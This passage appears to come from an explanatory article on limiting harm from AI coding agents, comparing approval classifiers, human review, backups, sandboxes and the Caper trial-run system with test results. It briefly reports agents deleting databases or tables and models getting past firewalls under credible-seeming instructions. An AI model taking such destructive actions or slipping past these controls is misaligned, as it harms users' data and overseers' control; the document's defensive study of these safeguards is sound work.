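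The advice works best if personal review is added to the classifier's check. A careful reader who catches half of all dangers has an expected loss of $100,000 when working alone. The expected loss is $22,000 with the classifier alone and $11,000 with both, if the reader also catches half of what the classifier misses. Switching to manual mode for an important change could therefore make it riskier. The reader alone does better than the classifier alone if the classifier misses 81% of the dangers, so personal review is most valuable when the agent has vague instructions and access to systems that other people use.

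### Reducing the damage from a wrong answer

Each expected loss above is a miss rate multiplied by the size of the loss, so a smaller loss lowers it whether people or the classifier do the reviewing. Suppose a company keeps a tested backup where the agent can't delete it, which cuts the cost of a wiped database from $200,000 to $10,000. The expected loss falls from $22,000 to $1,100 with the classifier, and from $173,000 to $8,600 with the tested people. A company with inattentive reviewers and a good backup therefore has a lower expected loss than one with the classifier and no backup.

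Restricting an agent's access can prevent some losses altogether. Willison notes that the most advanced models are very good at getting through firewalls when their instructions appear to come from a credible source, so he wants to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. One way is to use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The PocketOS agent, for example, could not have used an access token it couldn't read.

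A sandbox can also cut the number of prompts, because people don't need to approve actions that can't do damage. Ji and colleagues cite an 84% reduction in Claude Code. If the remaining 16% included all the dangerous requests, one prompt in 800 would be dangerous instead of one in 5,000. However, Anthropic describes sandboxes as hard to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability. An agent that updates a live website also needs some access to it.

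A delay can make deletions recoverable if the system hides the data immediately but erases it only after, say, 30 days, like the iCloud feature that saved Davidov's photos. Postponing the whole deletion by a day may not help, because nobody would notice a problem while the data was still there. If people noticed and reversed 80% of wrong deletions during the 30 days, the classifier's expected loss would fall from $22,000 to $4,400. The delay must also apply to backups, and the agent must not be able to skip it.

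Software can also run a command provisionally and undo it if the result is bad. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Caper that does this. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records what changes. A separate AI model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

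In one example, a user asked for a database update with `make migrate`, a command that also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the model blocked the command without having to read its code. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update. The same approach would help with `npm test`. If the test script tried to reach the live database, the report would list the attempted connection, and the customer records would survive because the network was off.

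Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 matching tasks with a harmless tool.

| Information given to the same AI model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks in which it blocked the command |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| These plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| These plus observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

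With predicted effects, the model caught more harm, but it still blocked most of the harmless tools because it couldn't be sure what they did. Observing the effects in a sandbox removed nearly all of these false alarms and added only about half a second to each allowed command.

In the same tests, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode's design. The researchers replaced auto mode's classifier model with one from OpenAI, so this figure is not an error rate for Anthropic's product. They also wrote these 102 tasks themselves, around the kind of hidden effect that Caper can observe. Caper's advantage was smaller on a separate benchmark of 682 tasks that they didn't write, where 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode's design and 19.7% with no approval step.

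The timing of the judgment also matters. The YoloFS system shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. In the hidden-damage tasks, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 runs, but 35.3% of all runs still ended in harm. A person normally also reviews the accumulated changes before they become permanent, which could catch more of the damage.

Restoring a saved copy can't retrieve a password that has left the computer. Caper avoids this by keeping the network off during the trial run, but then a command that needs a remote service can't finish. An agent that sends messages or payments therefore needs a limit on what it can send, or a pause before it sends anything.
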